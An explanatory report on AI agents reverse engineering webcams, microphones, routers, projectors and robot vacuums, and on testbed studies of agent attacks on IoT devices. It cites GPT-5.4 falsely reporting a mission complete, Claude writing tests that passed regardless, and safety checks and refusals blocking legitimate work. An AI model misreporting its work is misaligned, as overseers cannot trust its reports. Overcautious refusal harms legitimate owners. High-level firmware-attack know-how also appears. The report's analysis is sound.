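Calif's researchers broke into the television's browser themselves and then kept correcting Codex. Four months later, an engineer left much more of the work to an agent. In *Everything I own, owned*, Schlarp (2026) describes setting Claude Opus 5 to work on a webcam, a monitor, a microphone, a video capture card and a key light (a lamp for lighting someone's face on camera). He picked them because they were within reach. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus*, published on August 25, 2026, identifies him as Chaz Schlarp, a senior security engineer at Amazon. Anthropic had released Opus 5 on July 24, according to Willison (2026), so Schlarp had used the model for a month at most.

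"Taken over" fits some of the five devices better than others. Schlarp reports running altered firmware on the webcam and the light. He gained deep control of the microphone without altering its firmware. Claude worked out how to install new firmware on the monitor and the capture card, but Schlarp does not report installing an altered version on either.

### What Claude had to work with

Schlarp thinks peripherals are good targets for agents because each one is a tiny computer with a data connection to a larger one, and usually a way to update its firmware. For each device, he gave Claude the manufacturer's firmware and update program. Claude could also query the connected device, but at first was not supposed to change anything on it.

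The task was much the same for each device. Claude had to document the whole firmware, write its own update program, find out what protected the update process and look for hidden functions. The next steps depended on what it found and on what Schlarp wanted from the device.

A device's protection usually depended on whether it checked firmware with a checksum or a digital signature. A checksum is a number calculated from the firmware to detect whether the file was damaged on its way to the device. An attacker can alter the firmware and calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature can prevent this, because producing a valid one requires a secret key that only the manufacturer should have.

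### The webcam and the microphone

Schlarp wanted to know whether his Insta360 Link webcam could record with its light off, as in a well-known earlier attack called iSeeYou. The Link sits on a motorised mount that turns to follow the user's face, and its firmware includes several small vision models. The camera checked new firmware only against a checksum, and Claude found a way to replace the firmware from the attached computer without anyone touching the camera. It then wrote a tool to change how the light behaved, and in a quick test the green recording light stayed off. The mount tips the camera down when recording stops, so an attentive owner might still notice the lens pointing at them during a recording.

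People trust a recording light because they assume the camera cannot run unless the light is on. On the Link, the firmware controls when the light comes on. According to Insta360's manual, the light also flashes blue to confirm a hand gesture, so it serves as a general status light. Anyone who can replace the firmware can therefore control what the light shows.

The Shure MV7 microphone has a similar weakness. By then Schlarp was mostly curious, though he also wanted to update the microphone from Linux. Claude installed Shure's Windows software, traced its update server and downloaded the firmware. Schlarp found no real security in the update process.

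The more serious discovery was a command shell inside the microphone, a text interface that lets a connected computer give the microphone instructions. Its 48 commands include some that read and change the microphone's memory. No meaningful password protects the shell's four levels of access. Without installing new firmware, an intruder at the top level can disable the touch panel, so that the owner cannot mute the microphone by hand, and can make the mute light show the wrong state.

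### The monitor, the capture card and the key light

The project began because Schlarp wanted to permanently remove a recurring prompt to run "pixel cleaning" on his ASUS ROG Swift PG42UQ monitor. Claude found that no setting turned the prompt off, but it located the part of the firmware responsible. The monitor's checksum would not have stopped him from installing a modified version. He has not done so, because the monitor was expensive and he was afraid of breaking it. Claude did give him a script for controlling other features from Linux, such as an on-screen timer.

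Elgato's Cam Link 4K, which feeds video from another device into a computer, had no protection on its updates. Schlarp started Claude before going to bed and woke up to a description of the device and a working update program. This is the best evidence in the project that an agent can do the reverse engineering alone. But ktemkin had already published *Elgato Camlink Reverse Engineering Tools*, an unfinished collection of tools and example firmware for these products, and Schlarp does not say whether Claude used it.

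The Elgato Key Light Mini, which connects over Wi-Fi, was the only one of the five devices with a signature check. It rejects an update without a valid signature, but it checks only during installation. It has no secure boot, the start-up check described in the previous section, so altered firmware will run if it gets past the installer.

Schlarp asked Claude to look for a way around the signature check. The signature itself was sound, but Claude found a flaw in Elgato's software that let anyone on the same network change the light's memory and turn the check off. Schlarp confirmed the flaw by installing firmware that changed only the device name.

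| Device | Connection | Protection on updates | Furthest result reported | Agent hours | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 Link webcam | USB | Checksum | Recorded with its light off | 3.7 | 33 |
| ASUS PG42UQ monitor | USB and display cable | Checksum | Firmware change identified, never installed | 1.2 | 13 |
| Shure MV7 microphone | USB | No real protection | Command shell with control over muting and the mute light | 4.2 | 32 |
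| Elgato Cam Link 4K | USB | None | Working update program | 1.5 | 10 |
| Elgato Key Light Mini | Wi-Fi | Signature, checked only during updates | Ran altered firmware | 2.4 | 10 |
| Total | | | | 13.0 | 98 |

### What the averages leave out

Each device took an average of 2.6 hours of agent work and about 20 prompts. The webcam and the microphone together took 7.9 of the 13 hours and 65 of the 98 prompts. The light took less time than average and tied for the fewest prompts, even though it was the only device with serious protection.

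Schlarp took these figures from the session records. The hours cover only the time Claude was working, excluding long idle gaps. He spread the work over two weeks of evenings and does not say how long he spent reading results, handling devices or deciding what to try. The prompts include one-word messages telling Claude to carry on, so the count overstates how much he guided it. But a single prompt can also contain an expert's judgement. Someone with less experience might have stopped after seeing that the light checked signatures.

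He had also built an environment for Claude and learned how to use an agent well in it, and the thirteen hours don't include that work. In March 2026 he published *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude*, about making an old tabletop touchscreen computer work with modern Windows. By then he had a standard set of reverse-engineering tools for Claude, in an isolated environment where it could run them without asking permission.

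According to the same post, Schlarp had experience in security, software development and reverse engineering, but he had never written this kind of Windows software, didn't know the programming language Claude used and had only a loose grasp of PC machine code. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made up for those gaps over four weeknights. His general engineering knowledge still mattered, because he and Claude worked out a test setup in which Claude could restart a crashed machine and compare its work with the original software.

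Schlarp also caught mistakes that Claude had missed. After every test had passed, he saw that the camera images were garbled, and after Claude fixed that, he saw that they were flipped. Claude had not checked the images. A later review found that 34 of its 227 tests would almost always pass, whatever the software did. Claude had also abandoned a correct design and spent hours debugging an unnecessary replacement. The August account describes few such errors. The thirteen hours include any time lost to errors on the five devices, but the account doesn't show how often Schlarp had to catch them.

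The totals exclude attempts on other devices. Schlarp mentions getting root access to a commercial Dell display and running his own code on an Eaton backup power supply, but gives no times for either. He lists no device that he failed to hack, so his account cannot show how often an agent fails.

Someone repeating the project a few months later might also have had more trouble getting Claude to help. In November, Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that safety checks were blocking some Claude and Codex users from reverse engineering, although an OpenAI engineer said the blocks on Codex were mostly accidental.

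### More control for owners

Schlarp's first conclusion is that owners can now change almost any hardware they like after a couple of hours of mostly automated work. He looks forward to adding features to his webcam as easily as he changes the software on his computer. Other owners have used agents similarly on products that their makers had abandoned.

His results support a more modest version of this. He can now update his microphone and control his monitor from Linux, but the pixel-cleaning message, his original complaint, still appears. Claude had found the change that would remove it, but he held back because it might ruin the monitor, and easier reverse engineering doesn't make a device cheaper to replace.

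Five devices from one desk, plus a few more that he mentions in passing, are also limited evidence for a claim about "almost any hardware". Four of the five had no effective barrier to new firmware. The fifth had a flawed barrier, and a manufacturer could fix the flaw or add secure boot.

### Planting malicious firmware

Schlarp also warns that he would now assume someone could have planted malicious firmware in any device attached to a computer. Developing such firmware used to take so much work for each device model that people associated it with governments, but he had just handed most of that work to an agent.

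Claude reached four of the five devices through a cable from Schlarp's own computer. A stranger would first have to get hold of the device or run software on the computer. An intruder who has got that far may be able to record from the webcam anyway, so the main advantages of altering its firmware are that the recording light stays off and the change survives reinstalling the computer's operating system.

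An attacker might also reach the microphone through a web page. Chrome can let a page communicate with some USB devices if the user agrees, and Claude built one that let Schlarp operate his own microphone. A malicious page could use the same access without an earlier break-in, as long as the user accepted the browser's request. Schlarp warns that one careless click could leave a device permanently compromised, but he does not report testing a hostile page.

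Of the five devices, only the light was open to attack over Wi-Fi. It requires no password, so a guest on the network or malware on any computer in the house could replace its firmware. As with most Tapo cameras, a home router would normally block attempts from the internet. The light has no camera or microphone. At most, an intruder could use it as an unlikely place to hide on a home network and attack other devices, which Schlarp did not try. To use the devices that could spy on their owner, an attacker needed access to the computer.

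*Pwnd Blaster* (Moorats, 2026) describes an attack on Creative's Sound Blaster Katana V2X, a soundbar with a microphone, a USB connection to a computer and Bluetooth that is always on. Moorats could replace its firmware from up to about 15 metres away without pairing with it. His altered firmware made the soundbar act as a keyboard and type a harmless command into the attached computer, which ran it. He thought an attacker could also turn the soundbar into a listening device, but he did not build one.

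This is close to Schlarp's worst case, in which a microphone turns into a keyboard and types malicious commands when the room is quiet. He says operating systems are poorly equipped to help users stop such a change. Nobody in his project turned a device into a keyboard, but Moorats showed that doing so is practical on at least one product.

Moorats does not mention using AI, and the idea is much older than AI agents. CyberInsider traces it to 2014, when Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell presented "BadUSB", in which altered firmware turns an ordinary USB device into an attack tool. At first, an attacker had to get a malicious device plugged in. In 2025 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker could turn two models of Lenovo webcam, which did not validate their firmware, against the computer they were already attached to.

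The risk in the Lenovo case also depends on what access the attacker is assumed to have at the start. NVD's *CVE-2025-4371 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an attacker with physical access to the webcam. Eclypsium adds that someone could break into the computer over the internet and infect the webcam from there. An owner who considers only the first case might conclude that keeping the webcam in a locked room is enough to protect it.

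Skilled individuals and small teams could already plant firmware in a peripheral, so Schlarp overstates how far this was reserved for governments. His project is better evidence of how many device models one person can cover. He worked through five unrelated products from four manufacturers in two weeks of evenings, and an attacker who had broken into many homes would find a similar variety.

Schlarp imagines a worm that reverse engineers new devices as it encounters them. He thinks this hasn't happened because each device model needs its own analysis and testing the result requires the actual device. An agent can now do the analysis, and malware on an infected computer already has access to whatever is plugged in.

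The second obstacle is harder to remove than he suggests, because testing firmware can break the device. Moorats says the soundbar's recovery mode saved it many times, but he had to cut the power to enter that mode. Malware cannot unplug a device, and an owner will notice when a monitor stops working. An attacker could instead buy the same model and perfect the firmware on it before releasing the worm. The worm would then infect only the models the attacker had prepared for, which makes it a smaller threat than one that adapts by itself. Schlarp would not be surprised if an adaptive worm already existed, but he gives no evidence of one.

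### How the manufacturers responded

Schlarp says he shared everything in his post with the manufacturers. He gives no dates and reports no replies or fixes. He also published documentation and tools for each device, which lets other people check his results but could also help attackers. Elgato promises security updates for at least two years after it stops selling a product on its own website, so the light and the capture card may still be covered.

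Creative's response to Moorats is better documented. Moorats found no security contact, so he wrote twice through the company's support form in April 2026, but a spam filter caught his report. He then went to SingCERT, Singapore's computer emergency team, which passed on Creative's answer on June 3. Creative said it did not consider the problem a vulnerability because it presented no "cybersecurity risk".

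Moorats published his findings that day, along with a tool that let owners block the attack. Within days Creative removed the firmware downloads that the tool relied on, so owners had no official fix and could no longer use his. The company contacted him on June 11, later confirmed the flaws, and released new firmware on June 25. He found the fixes insufficient, and Creative issued further versions on July 2 and August 27. SingCERT published an advisory in October.

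Lenovo was more cooperative. After Eclypsium reported the webcam flaw in March 2025, Lenovo worked on it with its chip supplier, SigmaStar, according to CyberInsider. On August 8 Lenovo released update tools that added signature validation.

Requiring signed firmware would protect most of the devices on Schlarp's desk, unless attackers could switch off the check, as Claude did on the light. It would also stop Schlarp from installing his own firmware, because owners don't have the manufacturer's key. As a hacker, Moorats was glad that people could install what they liked on a soundbar they owned, but as a security professional he thought having no protection was bad practice. He points to phones, which can require the owner to unlock them before they accept other software. A webcam could require its owner to hold down a button before it accepts unsigned firmware, which would stop remote attackers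 but still let owners install what they want.

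## Owners using agents on their own devices

Most owners want to keep an old router working or find out what a cheap gadget is doing on their network, not replace the firmware on a webcam. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) argued on July 20 that agents have made such jobs worth doing for a single household. Programmers could always reverse engineer the devices in their homes, he writes, but it was seldom worth the effort. The manufacturer might change the undocumented behaviour they relied on at any time, so they also faced years of maintenance. With an agent, an attempt takes little effort, and little is lost if it fails. If the code later breaks, the owner can throw it away or have an agent repair it.

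Willison bases this on anecdotes he keeps hearing and gives no figures. Three cases from 2026 provide some detail. In each, the owner started out wanting something ordinary, but one owner ended up connected to thousands of other people's vacuum cleaners.

### Apple's retired routers

Apple has retired its AirPort routers. Owners change the settings with Apple's AirPort Utility program, which the company has said it will not support on iOS 27 or macOS 27. In *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, a paper hosted by Stanford University, Humphries describes using Codex with the model GPT-5.5 to build a replacement.

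The difficulty was that Apple had encrypted and never documented the protocol, the set of rules by which the program and the router exchange messages. Another programmer had worked out parts of the older version, and Humphries gave Codex that material.

Humphries first asked Codex to reconstruct the source code of Apple's program, but this was slow. Even the code for a button was mixed with graphics code unrelated to routers, and the reconstructed code was hard to check against a router's behavior. So he switched to studying the program in use. He worked through its menus by hand while recording the screen and the network traffic, and Codex matched his actions to the messages that followed. Codex also examined the program as it ran, and learned enough about the encryption to read the recorded traffic.

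Codex then wrote its own client and tested it against Apple's. A checking program compared the messages the two clients sent for the same task. When they differed, Codex revised its client and tried again, often several times before Humphries looked at the changes. Codex went through about 870 of these rounds and produced roughly 50,000 lines of code and tests.

The finished client works with both versions of the protocol on six models and four firmware versions. It can set up a router, change the same settings as Apple's program, erase a disk and install firmware signed by Apple. Humphries checked restarts, resets, disk erasure and other important functions on the routers themselves. He could not test a connection type that some internet providers use, and tried only a small fraction of possible network arrangements.

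This is step 2, understanding undocumented behaviour, on the ladder in the first section. The client logs in to the router the same way Apple's program does and does not change the firmware, so no security measure failed.

Humphries estimates that someone repeating the project with the finished method would need four to five days of human work instead of months. He does not say how long the original project took, including its false start, and the "months" are his estimate for manual work, which nobody did for comparison. The estimate also excludes the billions of tokens of model use and the four extra routers he had to buy. Few households would spend that much to keep one router going, so the project fits Willison's argument less well than a simple home automation does, although a finished client could serve every AirPort owner.

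### Why checking took longer than guessing

Codex quickly produced plausible explanations of the protocol, and most of the remaining work was finding out which were right. During the setup of one router, Apple's program sent a group of settings together, while Codex's client sent them in three parts. The checking program accepted this as equivalent, but the router rejected it. Later, a client that matched every recording from the first router failed on an older model that used the earlier protocol. Humphries then bought more routers and made new recordings.

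He names several obstacles to doing this with little supervision. Recordings of normal use miss the unusual situations most likely to expose a mistake. Every product needs a quick test of whether the replacement behaves correctly, and building that test can take nearly as much work as recovering the protocol. The agent has to choose the experiment that will settle the most important doubt and judge when it has tested enough. It also needs a safe place to try destructive actions such as wiping a disk, but a simulated router may be built on the agent's misunderstandings.

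Real routers are slow to restart and restore, and Humphries had to reset some of them by hand after Codex's experiments. Some experiments also made routers on his network broadcast weakly secured Wi-Fi networks. An owner who lets an agent experiment on a working router could open the home network to strangers without noticing.

For some products, understanding the protocol would not be enough. After Nest bought the smart-home company Revolv, it shut down the cloud service that Revolv's $299 hubs needed, and every hub stopped working. Other devices may obey only commands that carry the manufacturer's secret key. Humphries therefore wants manufacturers that end support to leave a way to run the device locally, release what replacement software needs, or transfer control to the owner. He regards recovery by an agent as a fallback for when manufacturers do none of these.

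### A 35-dollar projector

A new device may come with software that does things its owner never asked for. In *Reverse engineering Android malware with Claude Code*, St. John (2026) describes a Magcubic projector he bought on AliExpress for about $35. Within minutes of joining his Wi-Fi, the projector was trying to contact unfamiliar servers, although he had not opened a browser or installed anything. A filter on his home network recorded the attempts.

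He had half expected malware, because similar television boxes are known for it. A month earlier, Krebs on Security (2026) had reported that the Kimwolf botnet had infected more than two million devices, about two-thirds of them Android television boxes. Kimwolf uses infected devices to relay other people's traffic, including traffic for advertising fraud and attempts to take over accounts.

St. John did the first part of the investigation himself. He found preinstalled apps with names suggesting that they came from HTC, which had not made the projector. After gaining root access using a public tutorial, he disabled five apps, and the suspicious traffic stopped. He then read some of one app's code by hand. The app started when the projector did, contacted a remote server and downloaded something. But the developers had disguised the code, and he expected the rest to take days.

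He then gave Claude Code the decompiled apps and root access to the projector, told it that the disabled apps were the likely source, and asked for a full account of what they could do and which servers they used. Claude started by decoding text that the developers had hidden, such as web addresses and file locations.

The strongest confirmation came from St. John's own test, in which the traffic stopped when he disabled the apps. At least one of them was therefore responsible, but the test could not show which one or whether the traffic was harmful. The code he had read gives a better reason for concern, because an app that fetches material from a server every time it starts may let whoever runs the server change what the projector does after it is sold. He had established both points before Claude took over, so Claude's job was to investigate further a problem he had already found. *A $35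 projector has turned into a source of hidden cyberthreats*, from Azerbaijan's national computer emergency team, credits Claude with an important role in the analysis, but it relays St. John's blog and is not an independent test.

In a statement dated April 22, 2026, the projector brand Magcubic (2026) denied that the apps were malware and said they were necessary for local services. It also said that only projectors with a particular chip had the problem, that models with a newer chip did not contain the app, and that owners could install a fix while offline to remove "the risk". These claims seem inconsistent, because a harmless app should not need a fix and a necessary one should not be missing from newer models.

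This case fits Willison's argument well. Several days of an expert's time cost far more than a $35 projector, so without an agent it would have been sensible to throw the projector away. The inspection also needs no maintenance because St. John needed an answer only once, while an AirPort client has to keep working for years.

### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

Sammy Azdoufal, a French programmer living in Barcelona, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. *French programmer says he accidentally hacked 7000 robot vacuums* (Forster, 2026), an AFP report, puts the price of the top Romo models at about $2,000, so this was not a cheap device. Azdoufal used Claude Code to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers, then extracted his own vacuum's access token, which proves to the servers that he may see that vacuum's data. When his homemade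 app connected, thousands of other vacuums responded too.

The count is well supported. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) gives nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. A reporter from The Verge watched the access live, and Digitpatrox reposted the account as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. He had access to over 10,000 devices, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

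The reporter wondered whether Claude had invented the robots, so he gave Azdoufal the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had reviewed. Azdoufal, who was in another country, could tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. He also obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

The evidence that Azdoufal could watch strangers through their cameras is weaker, though Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports it as fact. He says he tested the live camera feed with a friend. During the demonstration, he bypassed the security PIN on his own vacuum and showed the reporter its video, but he could not see through the colleague's camera or steer that machine. DJI had already restricted those functions. The company later acknowledged that the flaw had created a "theoretical potential" for unauthorized access to live video.

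DJI described the cause as a permission validation issue on its servers. The servers accepted Azdoufal as a genuine user but did not properly check which vacuums he was entitled to access. DJI said that messages between vacuum and server had always been encrypted. Azdoufal replied that this encryption protects messages only on the way to the server, and does not help if the server then sends them to the wrong user.

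DJI says it discovered the flaw itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. It released a first patch on February 8, but the patch did not reach all of its servers. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, DJI told The Verge that the problem was fixed, but about thirty minutes later thousands of vacuums still responded during the demonstration. DJI completed a second update on February 10, and by the next morning Azdoufal could no longer see any vacuum, including his own.

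Other flaws took longer to fix. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), DJI fixed the PIN bypass by late February, paid Azdoufal $30,000 for one discovery and promised a wider system upgrade within a month. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found no evidence of misuse, but DJI had earlier told The Verge that it linked nearly all the activity it had identified to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions".

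Lichtenberg argues that coding tools like the one Azdoufal used make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. This case is weak evidence for that, because Azdoufal is head of AI at a holiday rental company and, according to Forster, used to work in cybersecurity. It is also unclear from these reports which parts of the work Claude did, and whether a beginner would have known what to extract from the vacuum.

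### From one device to the whole fleet

Azdoufal skipped most of the steps and didn't need a flaw in the vacuums. A home router shields most Tapo cameras from strangers, but it lets a cloud-connected vacuum open its own connection to the manufacturer's server. DJI's server already had a connection to every Romo, and it was passing on their data.

A smart sleep mask had a similar weakness. In *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker*, the mask's owner, aimilios, explains that the official app was unreliable, so he asked Claude to work out the mask's Bluetooth protocol and build him a simple control panel. He ended up able to read strangers' brainwaves and send them electric impulses as they slept. An MQTT broker is a server that passes messages between devices and apps; DJI also used MQTT. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other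 people's brainwaves* reports that he had used Claude to take apart the Android app, which contained login details that every copy apparently shared.

In both cases the owner needed to know how the app logged in, and the same login also gave access to other people's devices. The mask's manufacturer had apparently given every customer the same login. Azdoufal had his own token for the Romo, but the server did not limit it to his vacuum. The AirPort project carried no comparable risk, because each router checks its own password, and knowing the protocol does not help anyone get into a neighbour's router.

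Owners can do little to spot a server flaw before they buy a device or to protect themselves from it afterwards. The Romo had three security certifications, and DroneXL questions what they certified. An examination of the vacuum alone would have missed a permission error on DJI's servers. DJI says it will submit both the vacuum and its app to further independent audits. *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (Campbell, 2026) covers the launch of the second generation in September, and TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* connects the new model's privacy measures to the embarrassment over the first.

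A central flaw is at least quicker to fix. DJI closed the main hole for every customer within about two weeks of when it says it discovered the problem, and nobody had to install anything. TP-Link took about five months to tell Tapo owners about its fixes, and each owner then had to install an update.

### What separates repair from intrusion

Codex could replace Apple's program only after learning exactly which messages make a router change its password or wipe its disk. St. John stopped the projector's apps by taking full control of the device away from the manufacturer. An intruder would want the same knowledge and control. Humphries accepts that a system built to help owners could also extract login details or operate strangers' devices. He suggests working only on devices whose owners agree, writing new software instead of distributing the manufacturer's code, leaving login checks in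 place and reporting any flaws.

The differences are in who owns the device, who has agreed to the work and how many other people it can affect. Ownership can be unclear. Azdoufal owned his vacuum, but it could not work without servers that DJI controlled. NIST's guidance would count those servers as part of the product, yet buying a vacuum gives the customer no authority over them. Ownership was clearer in St. John's inspection, because the apps he disabled were on a projector he owned.

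Consent is even more complicated in the Romo case. The Verge's reporter got the serial number from the colleague who had the vacuum, and Azdoufal's friend took part in the camera test, but the owners of the other vacuums had not consented. Azdoufal came across their machines by accident, then deliberately catalogued 6,700 devices to demonstrate the flaw. The demonstration did some good because it showed that DJI had not fixed the problem, as it claimed. Azdoufal also thinks the flaw would have stayed open longer if he had followed the usual reporting rules. But he had been posting about his discoveries as he made them, which could have tipped off someone with worse intentions.

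The harm a mistake can do depends largely on how many devices are within reach. If Azdoufal's token had worked only on his own vacuum, a bad command would at worst have made that vacuum malfunction. The same experiment on a server that controls thousands of vacuums could affect other owners.

An agent has trouble judging ownership and consent. A decompiled app looks the same whether the user wants to repair a vacuum or spy through one, and anybody can claim to own a device. This is one reason the safety checks that Koebler described can get in the way of legitimate work. An agent can more easily tell how many devices it has reached. If the owner has one vacuum and thousands respond, something has clearly gone wrong, and a harness could stop the agent and ask what to do. The Verge's account does not mention Claude Code raising this concern.

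Repair and intrusion also place different demands on the agent. A replacement client has to handle every function its owner uses, and most of Humphries's effort went into this. An intruder may need only one function, such as starting the camera, and it only has to work once. But the intruder usually has to get past a password that the owner already has. Codex's success with the AirPort protocol is therefore little evidence that it could break into a locked router.

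Lower costs will help owners and attackers unequally. Criminals could always spread the cost of studying a popular camera over thousands of victims, so the work was worthwhile long before agents existed. A household that wants one lamp or projector to work properly has nobody to share the cost with, so it gains more when the work becomes cheaper. Attackers gain most on products that previously sold too few units to be worth studying.

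## Controlled tests on deliberately vulnerable devices

People who hack their own gadgets mostly write about their successes, so accounts like those of Schlarp and Phan can't show how often agents fail. Researchers measure this on testbeds, which are controlled sets of machines, often made vulnerable on purpose, where they can repeat an attack many times and count the results.

Some success rates in these tests exceed 90%. How much these rates show about an agent's ability depends on its task, because repeating a known attack is much easier than finding a new flaw or confirming a suspected one.

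### Thirteen known attacks, twenty times each

Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) report in *VEXAIoT* that their system's attacks succeeded in 247 of 260 runs (95.0%). The system used ChatGPT 5.1 to run two agents. A planning agent examined the target and decided what to attack, and an attacking agent chose a tool or a published exploit and ran it. When an attack failed, the planning agent passed the error to the attacking agent, which tried a different approach.

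The main target was IoTGoat, router firmware with deliberate flaws for people to practise on. It comes from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security weaknesses. The agents had ten tasks, such as recovering a weak password, reading personal data from a database and shutting down a service. They succeeded in 189 of 200 runs, or 94.5%. Most attacks took less than a minute.

The other target, Metasploitable2, is a training computer full of old, insecure software rather than an embedded device. Swinea and colleagues chose three of its services that resembled those on connected products, and the agents succeeded in 58 of 60 runs (96.7%).

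The model refused to help in seven of the thirteen failed runs, even though the researchers had worded their instructions partly to avoid refusals. In five others it wrote a faulty command and failed to correct it, and in one it made something up. Because more than half of the failures reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of skill, an equally capable model that never refused would probably have scored higher.

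### Why the score is so high

The flaws in both targets are widely documented, and the agents did not have to discover them. The system looked up each service in a public database of exploits and put the results into the model's instructions, which also listed the available tools and explained which attacks depended on earlier ones. With that much help, the planning stage's success in all 200 IoTGoat runs is not surprising.

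The model also seems to have recognised the exercise. In one published example, the instructions give a program's name and version but don't mention IoTGoat, yet the model's answer refers to "the IoTGoat challenge" and the flaw it is about. The model's training data probably included material about IoTGoat, although the name could also have come from the planning agent.

The number of runs makes the evidence look broader than it is. Repeating thirteen tasks twenty times each is a good test of consistency, but it is weak evidence of how the agents would do on other tasks.

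Real products are harder to break into. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) ran the web services of 5,256 real firmware images in an emulator and tried 33 public checks for known router flaws and default passwords. Only 336 of the images, about 6%, produced a positive result. Some checks apply only to particular manufacturers' products, and no agent was choosing among them, so the 6% is not directly comparable with the 95%. But an attacker knows that IoTGoat has a way in, and can't assume the same of a camera bought at random.

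Being able to repeat known attacks still matters, since *AutoFirm* found that known flaws stay in firmware for years, leaving many devices in use open to attacks that anyone can look up. But conventional tools can also repeat known attacks, and the router checks in *FirmPilot* came from one. Swinea and colleagues did not run such a tool against their targets, so their result doesn't show how much the agents added.

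Other studies of old, insecure services reported very different scores. The system in *APT-Agent* (2026) succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84.3%) against seven such services. PentestGPT, an earlier system that relies on a person to carry out its advice, scored 18.6% when that person was limited mostly to copying and pasting. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a small model running locally completed 9.5% of its tasks against Metasploitable2 in one run and 11.8% in another.

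Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. The small model was tested on a long list of services, while Swinea and colleagues chose three. All three AI systems reliably broke into the same file-transfer program, which contains a well-known backdoor, so a study that tested only that program would have found no difference between them.

### Industrial devices with no ordinary operating system

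*APIOT* (ElZemity, Arief and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on targets that imitated the small controllers and sensors used in industry, which have only kilobytes of memory. These devices have no command line and no files for an intruder to read, so a successful attack means crashing the device or changing what it controls. The agents had tools for composing network messages but no ready-made exploits, so they had to work out which messages a device would mishandle.

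The agents then had to protect the device and check that the protection worked. ElZemity and colleagues call this patching, but the agents only added rules that blocked or limited certain network traffic. The flaw stayed in the firmware, so an attacker who got around the rules could still exploit it. Such rules are a sensible stopgap when a manufacturer has not issued an update, and they are much easier to produce than corrected firmware, which someone would have to build, install and test without breaking the device.

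The paper's summary gives 290 runs and a 90.0% success rate, but that rate covers only the 70 main runs, of which 63 succeeded. The rate over all 290 runs was 89%. The other 220 runs tested particular conditions. All 40 runs over a slow, unreliable network succeeded, as did 27 of 30 runs without a set of safeguards in the harness and 128 of 150 runs comparing five models.

All seven failures in the main runs happened in one setup, where the agent succeeded in three of ten attempts. The targets sat behind two other machines and used a protocol that gives the sender little feedback. In the failed attempts, the agent crashed the first device but stopped producing answers when it had to plan how to reach the next. On the same network layout with a protocol that keeps a connection open, it succeeded in all ten attempts.

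The comparison of models used three tasks, with ten runs of each:

| Model | Simple attack, with hints | Attack in several steps, with hints | Simple attack, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The results don't give a clear ranking. GPT-5.4 completed the simple attack every time without hints, but failed all ten runs of the longer attack. In each of those ten runs, it looked around briefly, attacked nothing, and falsely reported that the mission was complete.

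ElZemity and colleagues sort failures into four types. An agent may use an attack meant for a different kind of device, repeat an action that isn't working, or finish attacking and never start on the protection. The fourth type is a crash that leaves the network in a state where the agent can't continue. GPT-5.4's ten early exits don't fit any of these types well, and the researchers describe those exits as a distinct kind of failure, even though they say the four types cover every failure they saw.

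The safeguards in the harness were mostly simple rules, such as stopping an agent from repeating the same action indefinitely or moving it to the next stage when it stalled. With the rules on, all 30 comparable runs succeeded, against 27 with them off, but this difference could be chance. The agents' behaviour is more informative. They repeated themselves about as often either way, but the rules cut the repetition short, and successful runs took about a fifth fewer turns with them on.

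The paper's conclusion that "attacker expertise is no longer the binding constraint" on attacking such devices goes too far. The firmware was deliberately vulnerable, and the agent could ask the lab's software about the state of the network, which a real intruder could not do. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold for hardened products or physical chips. They did show that agents can work on devices without the files and commands that most earlier tests relied on.

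### How far an emulated device resembles a real one

All the targets in *VEXAIoT* and *APIOT* were software, not physical products. Swinea and colleagues used virtual machines. ElZemity and colleagues used an emulator that could run only one controller of their main type at a time, so they filled out the larger networks with simple programs that crashed and recovered like the real firmware. Anthropic's study of small models, covered in the next section, also used an emulated network. Emulated devices are cheap and easy to reset, and an agent's mistake can't shut down a real factory.

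Firmware that runs well in an emulator is not representative of all firmware. Shen and colleagues tested FirmAE, a standard tool for starting firmware without its hardware. It got a web service running on 79.4% of the 1,122 images in a well-known benchmark, but on only 25.5% of a broader collection of 10,033. Researchers who use only the benchmark could easily conclude that emulation is about three times as reliable as it is on the broader collection.

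Agents can help with this step if they have the right harness. Shen and colleagues built a system that raised the success rate on the large collection of images to 52.4%, using specialised agents for tasks such as restoring missing settings and repairing the network connection. Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached 5.4% with the same time limit, far below the conventional tool. According to the paper, all the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the gap between the two systems apparently came from the harness.

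Similarly, when agents had to find and start the firmware themselves, the few successes that He and colleagues recorded came mostly where the hardest part of the job had largely disappeared. Agents triggered the real flaw in 16 of 450 runs, and 12 of those runs involved just two flaws. One flaw was in a device with the same type of processor as the test computer, so the firmware needed no emulation. The other was in a system that the manufacturer also offers in a version for ordinary computers.

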